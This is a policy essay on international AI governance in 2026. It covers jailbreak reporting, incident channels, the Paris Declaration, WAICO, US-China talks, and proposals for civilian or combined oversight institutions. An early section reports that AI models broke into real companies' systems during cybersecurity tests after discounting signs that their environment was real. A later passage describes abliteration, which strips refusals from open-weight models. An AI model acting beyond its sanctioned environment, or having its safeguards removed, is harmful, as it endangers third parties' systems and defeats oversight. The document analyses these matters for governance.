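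The episode may also discourage people from reporting faults, because a researcher who finds a jailbreak now has to consider that reporting it could lead the government to shut down the product. Anthropic has so far responded by opening a programme for outside researchers to submit jailbreaks and promising to tell the government quickly about significant ones.

Anthropic is also drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. Its proposal has four criteria:

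- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how much work it takes to turn it into an attack;
- how easily other people could find or obtain it.

The Amazon finding would have scored low on at least the first criterion, so a scale like this might have prompted a milder response in June. But to apply that criterion, assessors have to compare the model with the best tools available elsewhere, including in rival countries. So even a scale written for safety involves a judgement about strategic advantage.

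### Tests that reached real systems

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September 2026 in which its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company explained that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. It considered the models' behaviour reckless because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

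CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) describes a similar case. In July, OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI later acknowledged it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack.

Every country that tests models can learn from these accidents without becoming better at attacking anyone. Testers should make sure the practice network has no route to the internet, and should stop the test when a model reaches a machine they do not recognise. A report limited to such points would be much like an aircraft accident report.

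The incidents also gave rivals information that no company meant to share. A break-in at a real company is better evidence of a model's offensive ability than a score in a practice network, because the company had not set up its systems for a test. Developers could keep the exact method secret but could hardly hide the break-in from the victim.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private and confirms who sent them. In July 2026 Anthropic's researchers used an AI model to find a way to weaken HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures. They also found a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes both findings and notes that neither affected any system in use.

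The company was far less open in December. On the 5th it issued a joint statement with OpenAI (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers at the two companies, testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. The dates would have helped a rival estimate how quickly the models were improving.

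The companies say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public. The remedy is to move to post-quantum cryptography, a set of newer methods without these weaknesses that mathematicians designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to complete their own move in the first half of 2027. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported in *The world is not ending* that the government and the companies coordinated their statements after a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled financial markets.

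The finding is a warning to everyone who relies on the older methods, but it may also help anyone who knows the details to read protected messages or forge signatures. The US government learned of it before the public did, which gave it extra time to protect its own networks. It could also have looked for ways to use the weaknesses against others, though there is no public evidence that it did.

Anthropic published its methods in July, when no system in use was at risk, but withheld its December methods, when some systems were. These decisions are easy to defend, since publishing the December methods would have helped criminals as well as governments. But they suggest that companies will be least open about the findings that matter most to other countries' safety.

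The remedy is easier to share than the finding, because a bank in any country can adopt the new standards without knowing what is wrong with the old ones. But its government has to take the warning largely on trust. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery was new and valid after a briefing from the United States. Governments that Washington does not brief have to rely on public statements or their own researchers.

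### What rivals can still share

RAND considers it safer for the United States to avoid technical matters with China and focus on subjects such as incident reporting and risk-management protocols. Governments could probably separate incident reporting, terminology and test quality from strategic control.

An incident report can describe how the precautions failed and leave out how the model carried out an attack. A report on the Anthropic incidents could record the configuration error and what the company changed afterwards, without naming the flaws the models exploited.

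Agreeing on common terminology requires governments to give up even less. Two governments could agree on what counts as an incident, or on the difference between a narrow jailbreak, which unlocks one behaviour, and a universal one, which unlocks a whole class of them. This would be useful to Chinese and American officials, who start with different words for safety itself.

Governments could cooperate on the quality of tests without sharing results, because each could test its own models in secret under the same rules. Bucknall and colleagues mention the familiar problem that a model may score too high because it saw the test questions during training. They also suggest cooperating on tests in several languages, which requires people who know each language and culture well. Governments could agree that testers should report how many attempts a model had and whether its safeguards were on.

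Such rules have a small strategic drawback, since a state that tests its models well can also measure its progress towards better cyber weapons. They benefit other countries because a developer who tests carefully is less likely to release a dangerous model by mistake. Americans therefore have almost as much reason as Chinese citizens to want Chinese laboratories to know what their models can do.

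Even these subjects can become political. Bucknall and colleagues note that governments and companies often use international standards to promote their own interests, although they think the most influential standards bodies still work well. A government might, for example, press for a definition of "incident" that includes political speech it dislikes.

A more serious objection is that the parts of AI safety that are easy to separate leave out the gravest dangers. Governments could agree on every definition and testing rule without learning whether a rival's model could shut down a power grid. To find out, they would need test results, which would also be intelligence about the rival.

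Governments could still reveal more about how they test models. The NSA's benchmarks are classified, so a foreign institute cannot compare its own tests with them. The agency could keep the questions and scores secret but publish its rules for running the tests, including how many attempts it allows and its precautions for keeping a model inside the practice network.

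## What have governments and AI companies agreed or proposed, and where do they draw the line?

Several laws and treaties on AI exclude military use, much as the Chicago Convention excludes state aircraft. The newest declarations on frontier models mostly don't mention military use. In July 2026, 29 countries agreed to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). In September, the leaders of 20 states and the European Commission issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of Finland published. That month, the United States and China also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. In November, nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

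| Arrangement | Who takes part | Legal force | Who checks | Military or strategic use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2024 | EU states, and companies that supply AI there | Binding, with fines | European Commission and national authorities | Excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes |
| Council of Europe convention on AI, 2024 | States that ratify it, inside and outside Europe | Binding on them | Each party's own oversight body, and a conference of the parties | Excludes defence and lets parties exempt national security |
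| International network of AI institutes, 2024 | Ten founding members, including the United States, Britain and the EU | None | Members test models, sometimes jointly | No agreed limits |
| WAICO, July 2026 | 29 founding states, including China and Russia | Founding treaty | No inspection among its stated aims | Not mentioned in its stated aims |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | 20 states and the European Commission at publication | None | Independent evaluators, and perhaps a future institution | Not mentioned |
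| US-China AI channel, September 2026 | The two governments | Political promise | Each government decides what to report | Covers serious incidents; military crises have a separate arrangement |
| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | Nine governments and nine companies | None | National authorities and independent evaluators | Not mentioned |

### Military exclusions in law

The European Union's AI Act exempts AI systems that companies supply, or governments use, exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. According to its preamble, a company that sells one system for both defence and civilian purposes must obey the Act, but an army that uses a civilian system for defence need not, whether or not it modifies the system first. The Chicago Convention treats an ordinary airliner that an air force buys as a transport in much the same way.

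The Chicago Convention does not apply to police aircraft, which it treats as state aircraft, but the EU AI Act covers police AI systems and classes several police uses as high-risk.

The EU AI Act uses a computing threshold for general-purpose models as a safety standard, not as a limit on training. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine developers that don't comply.

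Aviation law partly closes the gap left by the exclusion by requiring due regard for civil aircraft. The AI Act places no equivalent duty on armed forces, although a military model that got into civilian computers by mistake could do as much damage as a company's model.

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. Britain, the EU and the United States were among the first to sign. The convention does not cover national defence. A party may also exempt activities that protect its national security, on the understanding that they respect international law, including human rights. This exclusion is slightly narrower than the EU's because a government that uses it must still, at least in principle, answer for how its intelligence services behave.

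The UN General Assembly's March 2024 resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI also covers only systems in the non-military domain. The Assembly adopted it without a vote, so governments found the exclusion easy to agree on, even in a non-binding resolution. One likely reason is that defence ministries did not have to examine the text closely, because it left out military systems.

### The network of national institutes

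National AI institutes formed an international network in San Francisco in November 2024. The founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China was not among them. The members later dropped "safety" from the network's name, which is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

The new name describes the work quite well. Members have tested the same models in several languages and compared their results to find out why two competent teams can get different scores. No member has to act on what the others find, and the network cannot require a company to hand over a model.

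A member institute's access to frontier models depends on its own government and on the companies. OpenAI reports in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* that its testing partnerships with the American and British institutes led to concrete improvements in its systems, but it gives no such example for the smaller institutes. The American and British institutes work most closely with the leading laboratories and have more to offer the network than to gain from it, which may limit how much they share.

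The signatories of the Paris Declaration want the network to make evaluation methods and results "more comparable and accessible" to countries in different regions. The network is the closest thing AI has to a common technical body, but unlike ICAO, it cannot adopt Standards that every member must either follow or openly decline.

### The organisation in Shanghai

China proposed WAICO in 2025, but no country formally announced that it would join until the signing ceremony on 16 July 2026. Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with 10 African countries and 12 Asian countries, including Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan. She names no G7 country.

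Under its founding agreement, WAICO will be an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. Its aims are to promote cooperation and global governance, and to ensure that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair". These aims are broad enough to cover both training engineers in Laos and testing frontier models. They include no duty to recognise another member's certificates and no right to inspect, which gave ICAO's standards much of their effect.

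Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, presented the organisation chiefly as an answer to poorer countries' demands. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that he called it a response to the "Global South". António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the ceremony and told the conference the next day that every nation needed "a seat at the table". Governments with no frontier laboratory probably want access to Chinese technology and training most, and may care less about a common safety rule.

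A state can support both WAICO and the Western-led initiatives. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised China's leadership in creating WAICO and in September also signed the Call for Control. A state that wants technology from both sides has good reason to sign both documents, especially when neither requires it to give anything up.

### The Call for Control

The prime minister of Norway and the president of Finland head the Call's list of signatories, which also includes the leaders or foreign ministers of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. They cited recent break-ins by AI systems. Despite its title, most of the Call concerns human control over AI rather than control of states' capabilities.

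The Call asks companies to develop safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. Companies cannot make tests mandatory for one another, so this request depends on governments passing laws. The Call also asks governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. Finally, it asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

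The third request comes closest to security control. A meeting of states to discuss a new capability still would not limit anyone, but it would give governments a place to negotiate limits. It would also require an outsider to know that a developer had crossed the threshold, so the institution would need test results or computing figures that governments now treat as sensitive.

Neither the United States nor China was on the list when the Finnish president published it on 21 September, although the statement remained open to other leaders. Australia and New Zealand were in a similar position in 1944, when they proposed international ownership of airlines and the United States, which had most of the aircraft, refused. The Call asks for much less, so its supporters have a better chance of getting some of what they want.

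The UN Security Council met to discuss AI on 23 September, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was due to address it (Curi, 2026, *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*). The Council was already divided on the subject. At its debate a year earlier, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, had rejected any attempt by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. Since then, Washington has become more willing to discuss AI risks directly with Beijing.

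### The Paris Declaration

The governments that signed the declaration in Paris were Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. The companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Google and Meta, which both develop frontier models, did not sign, and neither did any Chinese company. The American government did not sign either, so the signatories' most capable models come from companies whose own government has made no such promise.

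Only governments sign aviation treaties, but in Paris companies signed alongside heads of government, which reflects how much of the knowledge about frontier models is held by the laboratories. The signatures create no legal duty, and the text sets no penalties.

The signatories made commitments in three areas. The first is a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with particular attention to cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They agreed to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could include benchmarks and stress test results.

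The declaration does not define "non-sensitive", so each signatory can decide what to hold back. An institute might publish how well a model's safeguards work but withhold the model's score without them. The declaration also does not draw a line between safety and strategic capability, and the people who classify documents will probably draw it case by case.

In the second area, responsibility, developers promised to follow safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, to accept independent evaluation, and to disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks. They also promised mechanisms to shut down models "within their control", including during training and internal use.

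That qualification matters because several signatory companies publish model weights and cannot switch off other people's copies. Users can also alter a copy so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests, a technique called abliteration. The signatories acknowledge the risk and say it is important to address it while keeping the benefits of open models, but they do not commit to a particular remedy.

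The third area is incident reporting, where governments and companies promised to align how they classify incidents and to share timely information on serious cyber incidents and losses of control. They agreed only to explore whether a new mechanism would help. Governments also promised to give whistleblowers confidential channels and protection from retaliation, which could bring out information that neither a company nor its government wants to report.

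### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China held their first AI dialogue within their regular trade consultations, at a round in the United States in September, according to the Chinese commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Curi reported that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, the Chinese vice premier, discussed notifying each other when an AI incident reached the level of a national security risk. Because AI is part of the trade talks, either side could delay progress on one subject to win concessions on the other.

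The governments confirmed the plan at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced an AI dialogue, with its next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The American text, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls these a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", because President Trump dislikes the term AI and has proposed a replacement.

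The new name adds a second translation problem to the one *anquan* causes. Researchers use "superintelligence" for a future system far more capable than people, whereas the White House uses it for AI in general. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said they had discussed superintelligence and were both strongly interested in it. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) notes that he did not define it. He may have meant machines that escape human control, or the AI industry as a whole.

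*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reports that the two governments also agreed at the September summit to sign a separate memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces and improving communication in a crisis. The AI channel would still serve strategic as well as safety purposes if the threshold for using it is a risk to national security. An aviation authority, by contrast, reports an engine fault whether or not it matters to an air force. The incidents that Bessent and He discussed are those that the two states would most want to conceal.

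In New York on 10 November, Bessent said each government would be able to warn the other quickly about a serious incident involving its models, and the two would compare how they review advanced models before release and keep people responsible for oversight. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* reports his warning that cooperation would not mean the two countries' interests always aligned. A week later, public statements had still not explained who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*.

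Nobody outside the two governments would check whether each reported everything it should. A warning such as "one of our models has escaped and may be in your networks" would help the other side limit the damage, but it would also reveal that the model was capable of this, and the recipient might suspect a deliberate attack. Early warning is most useful when both sides have agreed beforehand what information to send and what the recipient will not infer from it.

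Trump and Xi also agreed at Shenzhen to set "minimum guardrails" for AI, BigGo Finance reported. According to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), the United States had tightened its limits on sales of advanced AI chips to China shortly before the meeting, and the two sides left their disputes over chips and export controls unresolved. Both governments are thus willing to discuss how AI models should behave while competing over who can build them.

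In October, China's commerce and science ministries also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, citing the risk that AI might escape control or spread improperly. Export controls limit what foreigners can obtain, so they serve strategic ends whatever their stated purpose. The ministries may be sincere, but their explanation shows how easily a government can describe a strategic restriction as a safety measure.

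### Weapons and human decisions

Trump and Xi have made one promise that applies directly to armed forces. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In November 2024 Xi and President Biden affirmed the narrower principle that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

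The word "involved" is broad enough to cover both an officer who studies each target before approving an attack and one who approves two hundred targets in a minute because a model recommended them. Like the Hague bombing rules of 1923, the promise restricts how armed forces behave but does not limit which systems they may own. It would be hard to verify, because an outsider who sees a missile strike cannot tell whether a person or a program chose the target.

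Multilateral talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members set up a group of government experts for these talks, which began work in 2017. Members later asked the group to draft elements of a possible instrument by consensus and to report to the treaty's review conference, scheduled for November 2026.

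Under consensus rules, any participating government can block an agreement. Russia has opposed new binding rules on autonomous weapons. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a General Assembly resolution calling for further consultations, while Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked governments to conclude a treaty by 2026 banning weapons that operate without human control. At the start of December 2026, no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons was in force.

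The experts work separately from the AI institutes and deal with different systems. Governments disagree mostly about weapons that select and attack targets, many of which need far less capable AI than a frontier model. An intelligence service can use the most capable general-purpose models for cyberattacks without any weapon of the kind under negotiation. A successful weapons treaty would therefore leave out much of the strategic use of frontier models.

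### Access for those who follow the rules

Sam Altman made the most ambitious company proposal for an international body in a *Financial Times* article on 1 July. He called for an American-led forum of government representatives and independent experts that would set standards, assess capabilities and risks, and make the technology available to nations and companies that "participate and follow the rules". SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that he cited aviation safety rules, international financial standards and the IAEA as models.

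Countries would have some reason to follow the standards because they could otherwise be denied access, as in aviation. But any country can turn away a substandard airliner, while only the few countries with frontier models could refuse access in Altman's forum. A participating country would depend on the United States to supply the technology and to judge whether it had followed the rules.

The proposal includes a good deal of strategic control under the heading of standards. Washington would probably not admit a rival on equal terms, and the June order against Anthropic's models showed how quickly it could cut off users it had admitted. Altman's partial answer was that no single country should be allowed to dominate the technology. He also wrote that the forum could guard against the commercial pressures that lead companies to race unsafely.

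Others wanted firmer rules. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued for something closer to the FAA, which certifies aircraft before they can fly. Analysts at the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, recommended that the G7 accept the industry's offer to help write standards only if those standards were enforceable. AI training is harder to inspect than an aircraft or an enrichment plant, according to SiliconANGLE, because outsiders see little of what happens in a data centre during training.

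### Standards without licences

In its June policy blueprint, OpenAI proposed mandatory government evaluation of the most capable models, but no government veto. It wrote that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American testing body, should recommend precautions and "not … approve or block deployments". Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* reproduces a criticism that the document is unclear about what should happen if evaluators find a model too dangerous to release. OpenAI also wanted a federal law to override state laws on the same risks.

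On 21 September, the company proposed a similar approach internationally in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. One part of the proposal would help national and international standards for frontier models fit together, and the other would create common measurements and protocols for reporting incidents. The company wanted the United States to lead. According to Curi, national AI institutes would help set the standards through CAISI, and the rules would cover incidents both during testing and after release.

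OpenAI's plan contains safety standards but no security control, since no government would have to limit its own models. It is also weaker than aviation's rules, because an aircraft cannot fly abroad without a certificate that its own state has issued or accepted. If a government can only recommend changes, a company may disagree with the standard and release the model anyway. The company would then face criticism and perhaps lawsuits, which may deter only careful firms.

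There is a reasonable case for leaving out licences at first, because test methods change quickly and an official with the power to stop a release could act on a bad test or for political reasons. OpenAI has a commercial interest in that argument, but outsiders can see the risk in the June order too.

Private checks could partly fill the gap. OpenAI helped found the Appia Foundation, which the Linux Foundation hosts, to turn international standards into practical criteria that third parties can use to check products. OpenAI also wants evaluators of frontier models to disclose which system they tested, what tools it had, how they drew out its abilities, what resources they used and how they validated the result. A foreign regulator that trusted the evaluator could use such a report without repeating the test.

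### Limits on capability

On 30 November OpenAI proposed going beyond safety standards. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman wrote that there were reasons to limit "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". The limits would move as human abilities grew and confidence in safety improved. At each threshold, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going further.

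According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the first check would assess how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI left open the exact threshold and how to pass. It suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text (lower is better), which several laboratories could calculate on the same texts and compare. The company also said it had paused training and evaluating its most capable models to work on safety, even though this hurt its competitive position.

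OpenAI decided to publish how its perplexity scores had changed over time, which competitors and foreign governments can use to infer something about its rate of progress. Five days later, OpenAI and Anthropic withheld the dates of their cryptography findings. Rivals could have learned the same kind of information from those dates.

The November proposal's requirement to show safeguards is a safety standard, while its overall limit on how far AI may exceed people would be security control if governments adopted it. OpenAI has elsewhere promised to advocate international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop".

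A limit of this kind could not easily exempt armed forces. If companies stopped at an agreed level while military laboratories went on, outsiders would know least about the most capable systems, and companies might move their work into defence projects to escape the limit. Altman and Brockman acknowledge in the same article that the most capable systems matter increasingly to countries' security. To make the limit effective, governments would have to inspect one another's military computing, which no agreement signed so far requires.

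## Should AI have one international institution or two?

Researchers have proposed several institutions that would do more than the agreements governments have signed so far. Some would supervise only civilian AI and leave military AI to other treaties. Others would apply one set of rules to every powerful model, whoever trains it.

### Rules for civilian AI only

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) based on ICAO, on the UN's shipping agency and on the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses how well countries fight money laundering. The IAIO would certify states, not companies or individual models. Its rules would cover all AI except systems built "under the direct authority of the state" for sensitive purposes such as military or intelligence work.

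The system would work in six steps:

1. The IAIO and national regulators agree on minimum standards for frontier models.
2. Each state writes the standards into its own law. In the version that Trager and colleagues sketch, it licenses the training and release of models above a compute threshold, the companies that train them, and large data centres. Data-centre operators have to refuse unlicensed companies and report customers who train frontier models.
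3. The IAIO examines whether the state has adopted the standards and whether its regulator can enforce them. If so, it certifies the state.
4. Certified states ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states.
5. Certified states may also stop exporting specialised chips and other inputs to uncertified ones.
6. The IAIO may make these trade limits a condition of certification, so that a state that drops them loses its own certificate.

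Suppose a carmaker builds its driver-assistance software on an AI model from an uncertified country. Certified states would turn the cars away, even if the factory were in a certified state. This would give the carmaker a reason to choose another model and the uncertified government a reason to seek certification.

The last step deals with a common weakness of international agreements. A government that punishes another usually loses something itself, such as trade, so each government hopes that others will do it. If certification depended on enforcing the trade limits, a government that wanted to stop would have to change its own law and give up its certificate. However, if one very large market left, others might follow.

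Some evidence supports relying on trade. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and others, which found that international treaties with a trade component were much more likely to have their intended effects. But an import ban on AI would be harder to apply than a ban on unsafe aircraft. An airport official can see which airline has landed, but a customs officer cannot tell which model a carmaker used and would have to rely on the manufacturer's records. Many AI products also cross borders as software, without passing through customs.

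In countries with frontier laboratories, national regulators would inspect the companies, so foreign officials would not see company secrets. A small state without enough experts could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies.

Some secrets could still leak through the standards. To set a compute threshold, officials need to know what developers can now achieve with a given number of operations. Trager and colleagues suggest that a state could recommend a standard without giving its technical reasons, much as intelligence services give the IAEA information without revealing their sources. Other states would then have less reason to accept the standard. Trager and colleagues' example threshold, 10<sup>24</sup> operations, dates from 2023, and they expected regulators to adjust it.

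Jianyun Huang, a law researcher at Sun Yat-sen University, also favours a civil mandate. Writing on Völkerrechtsblog in July 2026, Huang called for a much more powerful version of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which 29 states had agreed to found eight days earlier. Huang's version would set binding standards for high-risk civilian uses and monitor compliance. Governments would begin with a general treaty and add detailed protocols as they agreed on them. Military uses would need "distinct treaty instruments".

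Huang also wants the organisation to prevent the concentration of AI capabilities from undermining global stability. That goal is hard to reconcile with a civil mandate, because a government's most destabilising capabilities may be in its armed forces.

### Dividing the work by function

Another approach is to give separate bodies separate jobs. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, describe four:

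- a commission of experts to assess the opportunities and risks, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate;
- a governance organisation to write standards, help states apply them and perhaps monitor compliance;
- a partnership of governments and companies to widen access to advanced AI, as Gavi does for vaccines;
- a joint research project on AI safety, comparable to the CERN physics laboratory.

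None of these divisions separates safety standards from security control. The governance organisation could do both, since Ho and colleagues group standards, monitoring and the control of inputs such as chips under it. In their assessment, safety standards help to harmonise regulation and make AI development safer, but of the three functions, only monitoring and control of inputs deal with the dangers of rivalry between states.

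They think agreements that limit states' own AI development are further off, because governments would fear that others were cheating and that inspectors would pass on their secrets. The access partnership could offer its technology as an incentive to states that accept limits on military AI, but those states' armies could use the same technology.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes two linked institutions. An international agency would develop safeguards for frontier AI and monitor compliance, at first remotely and later perhaps by inspecting the largest data centres. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", participating states would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that met the agency's safeguards. The agreement is modelled on Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which restricts exports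 of nuclear material to states that do not comply with IAEA safeguards.

Under the chip agreement, manufacturers and sellers would first record each transfer in a registry, which Belfield thinks could start with reports from just six companies. Auditors would later check at random that chips were where the registry listed them. New chips might eventually have built-in controls. For example, a chip could answer a coded signal, and its response time would show whether it had been moved far away. It might also need regular electronic approval to keep working at full speed.

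Belfield objects that organisations such as ICAO have no non-proliferation regime behind them. He is right about aviation, but the objection is weaker against the IAIO, because its optional export limits would also deny chips to states outside the system. The two proposals differ more in what they would inspect. The IAIO would mostly examine governments, whereas Belfield's agency would monitor companies and data centres, though he describes the difference as a matter of degree.

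Both of Belfield's institutions deal with frontier training, so they do not divide into a civilian one and a military one. The control of chips gives states a reason to accept the monitoring. He expects the agency to consist of American allies at first, without China. The approach depends on compute remaining the main source of progress, and he acknowledges that the case for it would be much weaker if better algorithms or new training methods changed that.

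### One treaty for companies and armies

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a treaty that would ideally cover public and private models, including military ones. Developers could train models above a compute threshold only under close supervision. Public testers, such as the national AI institutes, would examine each model at intervals during training, with access to its inner workings. If they judged the risk unacceptable, states would have to ensure that the developer paused.

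The treaty is conditional because it would let training continue as long as the testers are satisfied. It would restrict models based on their size and risk, regardless of who owns them. Scholefield and colleagues would not exempt even an international research laboratory.

Governments would verify compliance by tracking chip sales, using satellites to look for data centres, monitoring energy use and carrying out inspections. Accredited private auditors would examine companies' security and management. An international institution might conduct the inspections, but each state would be responsible for enforcing a pause on its own territory.

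Agreeing on the threshold would be difficult. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed span a ten-thousandfold range, from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The tests are also uncertain. Britain's AI institute said in 2024 that evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe, and a state ordered to pause its own military programme would have a strong incentive to dispute the result.

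The United States and China would need to take part in the treaty. Scholefield and colleagues accept that governments and the public may first have to see the risks differently, and they recommend building up incident reporting in the meantime.

### The case for dividing

Civilian rules may be quicker to agree because they can build on laws that governments are already writing. Arms control usually takes longer and often fails. Governments struggled to agree on checks for the Chemical Weapons Convention and never agreed on any for the Biological Weapons Convention. According to Belfield, American drug companies lobbied against checks on biological weapons in the 1990s because they feared losing trade secrets. An AI agency that referred violations to the UN Security Council, as the IAEA does, would also depend on the agreement of the five permanent members.

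In 2023 Trager and colleagues recommended that governments agree on the structure of a civilian regime within six months of a global summit. Three years later, no organisation certifies states' regulation of AI, although leaving out military uses was meant to make agreement easier.

A civilian body could also have a wider membership. Ho and colleagues note that standards drawn up by many countries are more likely to last, while small groups of leading or allied states can act faster on urgent risks. With two institutions, a broad organisation could maintain minimum safety standards while a smaller group agreed on stricter rules for chips or military models. If one body did both jobs, a state excluded from the chip agreement would probably be excluded from the safety work too. This could matter a great deal, since Belfield expects that China would not join.

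Experts may trust each other more in a body that cannot impose an embargo. An engineer who reports that a model evaded its safeguards wants other laboratories to learn from the fault. But if the report could also lead to a chip embargo, the engineer's government would have a reason to censor it. Trager and colleagues add that the leading states' interests diverge more on AI than on aviation or nuclear energy. They therefore doubt whether the new organisation should be part of the UN, and suggest that it could be independent or a public-private partnership.

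Separate bodies would also protect safety work if arms talks failed, as ICAN's work continued after the Geneva conference collapsed. The main counterexample is the IAEA, which handles both safety standards and nuclear inspections. But its safety standards are mostly voluntary, so a state in a dispute over inspections has less to lose by staying involved in the safety work.

### Objections to dividing, and replies

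A civilian body would not cover some of the gravest dangers, because armed forces control most of the world's most destructive capabilities. Trager and colleagues accept this and call for work on military AI in parallel. They reply that companies, not governments, were developing the most advanced models. In 2022 the US government invested about $3 billion in AI, while American companies invested $47 billion. If an army buys its models from companies, the civilian regulator will already have examined them.

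This reply is reasonable while companies lead, but it depends on who orders the training as well as who does it. A company might train a frontier model for a defence ministry, using the same staff and chips it uses for its public products. Under Trager and colleagues' definition of civilian AI, that model could count as military. Governments could weaken the rules by giving more companies such contracts.

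Another objection is that military developers need supervision most. Trager and colleagues point out that states behind in a race may be especially willing to neglect safety to catch up. An accident with a military model could also spread to civilian networks in other countries. Trager and colleagues reply that armies rely on civilian technology, so civilian standards would influence military ones even without a legal obligation.

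That is plausible for matters such as protecting model weights, where armies and companies want the same thing. It is less convincing for safeguards against misuse. A cyber command wants a model that will help it break into foreign networks, so it would remove the refusals that a civilian regulator requires. Civilian standards would therefore have the least influence on the models that other countries feared most.

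Safety standards might also legitimise an AI race. A government could cite its certificate as evidence that its AI programme was responsible while its armed forces secretly developed more dangerous systems. This objection is an inference from how certification works, and it cannot yet be tested because no state has such a certificate. Stating on the certificate that it covers only civilian regulation would help, because opponents could then more easily challenge a government that claimed otherwise.

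Refusing to write standards would not stop the race either. Common minimum rules at least remove one reason to race carelessly, because a government can tighten its regulation without fearing that competitors will gain by keeping theirs lax. Rules on protecting weights and stopping models during training would also be useful if governments later agreed to a pause.

The last objection is that governments may set up a safety body, which is easier, and never return to security control. Once ministers have announced the new body, they may feel less pressure to discuss military systems. In *Silicon Sovereigns*, Chesterman (2025) warns that institutions that might have prevented the first true AI emergency may come too late even for the second.

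His essay also contains a reply. He finds no political appetite for anything as elaborate as the IAEA for AI. In 2024 UN members agreed on a Global Digital Compact that did not mention an agency and asked only for a proposal for an office to coordinate the UN's work. Even the Call for Control in 2026 asked governments only to explore the idea of an institution. If governments will not accept the stronger institution, rejecting the weaker one does not make the stronger one more likely.

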